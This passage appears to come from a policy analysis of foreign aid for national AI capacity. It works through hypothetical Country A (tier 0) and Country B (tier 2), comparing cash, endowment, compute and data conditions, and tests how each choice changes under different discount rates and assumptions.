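- **Tier 2, "AI ready":** mid-sized computing clusters, a strategy in use and some start-ups.
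- **Tier 3, "AI-enabled":** stable power, skilled workers and AI in wide use.
- **Tier 4, "AI developers":** the capacity to train large general-purpose models.

In tiers 0 and 1, the United Nations expects taxes, philanthropy or aid to pay for AI capacity, because private investors rarely earn enough there. Development banks and partnerships with companies become realistic sources of funding as a country moves up the tiers. By tier 4, private capital pays for much of the growth.

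Country A is in tier 0 and probably has no AI strategy. By mid-2026, only one of the world's 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published one, according to the World Bank. The United Nations wants to match donated computing credits and courses to requests based on each country's strategy, so a government without a strategy is likely to get whatever the giver has to spare.

Country B is a tier 2 country that also has 20 million people but an output of $100 billion. The same $400 million is only 0.4% of its output. It has 5,000 people who can each use AI chips for 2,000 hours a year, or 10 million hours in total. Renting those hours costs $50 million. Owning about 1,430 chips and running them 80% of the time costs $34 million, so a national cluster makes sense.

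| Yearly spending | Country A, tier 0 | Country B, tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash around childbirth | $190 million | None |
| Budget support | $132 million | $100 million |
| Endowment | $60 million | $150 million |
| Computing power | $4.6 million | $34 million |
| Models and local services | $11.5 million | $26 million |
| Language, data and testing teams | $1.9 million | $40 million |
| Finance for start-ups | None | $50 million |

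Country B's AI share is 37.5%, because it has people and companies that can use the money. After a decade, its larger endowment would pay about $46 million a year in today's money, enough to keep the cluster running. The endowment could be partly invested in shares of AI companies if many of Country B's citizens work in call centres. Country B can also pay for chips itself, so the giver's most useful contribution may be an export licence and an early delivery date.

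The tiers are a poor guide to the rest of the mix because they measure only AI capacity. A country with good engineers may still have a treasury that loses money. A capital city can also be in tier 2 while the countryside around it is in tier 0.

### Both offers against the refused clauses

Personal data is the greatest weakness in Country A's offer. The childbirth payments need a list of pregnant women, and the AI services will collect health questions. The government should keep the list, and the giver should see only totals and an independent audit. The provider's right to any data must also end when its service does, or Country A will still have duties after the money stops.

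Parliament has to see the whole package before the government signs it. The endowment needs a law anyway, so parliament could approve both together. The agriculture ministry should keep its field advisers in case the chatbot fails. If the language teams' recordings help a foreign company improve its model, the contract should guarantee Country A a fixed amount of free use.

For Country B, the danger lies mainly in the conditions attached to the chips. A giver may want the country to remove a rival's equipment, adopt the giver's AI standards while UN talks continue, or promise not to regulate the giver's companies. Governments have refused similar demands in other fields. Country B should reject these three conditions, but it can accept a duty to guard the chips and report thefts. If the giver can cut off supplies on safety grounds, Country B should also insist on an independent panel.

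Country B may not want to look like a recipient of aid, so it could turn down a grant that Country A might welcome. The giver could instead sell Country B computing time at cost and invest in its start-ups alongside local funds.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Country A's main choice is between yearly money and an endowment, and it depends on how much the government values money now over money later. Suppose the government has to borrow at 10% and uses that rate to compare the two. The ten yearly payments of $400 million are worth $2.46 billion today. The endowment's income is worth $97.3 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), or $1.22 billion, where 0.02 is the yearly rise in payments. Yearly money is therefore worth about twice as much to this government.

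At a discount rate of 5%, the payments are worth $3.09 billion and the endowment's income is worth $3.24 billion. Above about 5.2%, the payments are worth more. The calculation also shows why governments raid their funds. At 10%, the right to spend the income is worth $1.22 billion, but a government that can spend the capital at once gets $3.24 billion.

| One change for Country A | Result | Does it reverse the choice? |
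|---|---|---|
| Specialists rise from 500 to 5,000 | Useful compute is worth $50 million a year | No |
| Chip rental prices double | Useful compute is worth $10 million a year | No |
| All 20 million people ask ten questions a day at the lower token price | Useful model access is worth $146 million a year | No |
| Leakage from the budget rises from 7.5% to 15% | Budget support is worth $340 million a year, less than direct cash | Yes, from the treasury to households |
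| The government discounts at 5% instead of 10% | The endowment is worth slightly more than the payments | Yes, to an endowment |
| The giver stops after three payments | The payments are worth $1.0 billion, the endowment $1.22 billion | Yes, to an endowment |
| The giver will donate only goods | The country can have useful goods or nothing | Yes, to goods |

A government should worry most about payments stopping early. With four payments instead of three, yearly money is still slightly better, at $1.27 billion. Three years is less than one term of office in many donor countries. The cuts of 2025 took aid back to where it was before 2015, according to Global Policy Forum's *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow*. A government that doubts the giver will keep paying for four years should ask for the capital. If the giver can't pay $3.24 billion at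 once, it could put the first few years' payments into the endowment before starting any yearly programme.

If a cloud company offers only computing time, Country A should take the million hours it can use, provided the conditions cost it less than $5 million a year. It should then try to exchange the rest for cash. The full gift costs the company at least $184 million a year, so a cheque for $50 million would leave both sides better off.

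Whether a cluster makes sense for Country B depends on demand. If its specialists use 6 million hours a year instead of 10 million, the chips are in use only 48% of the time and each useful hour costs $5.70. Renting at $5 an hour is then cheaper, and the giver should offer reserved cloud hours until demand grows.
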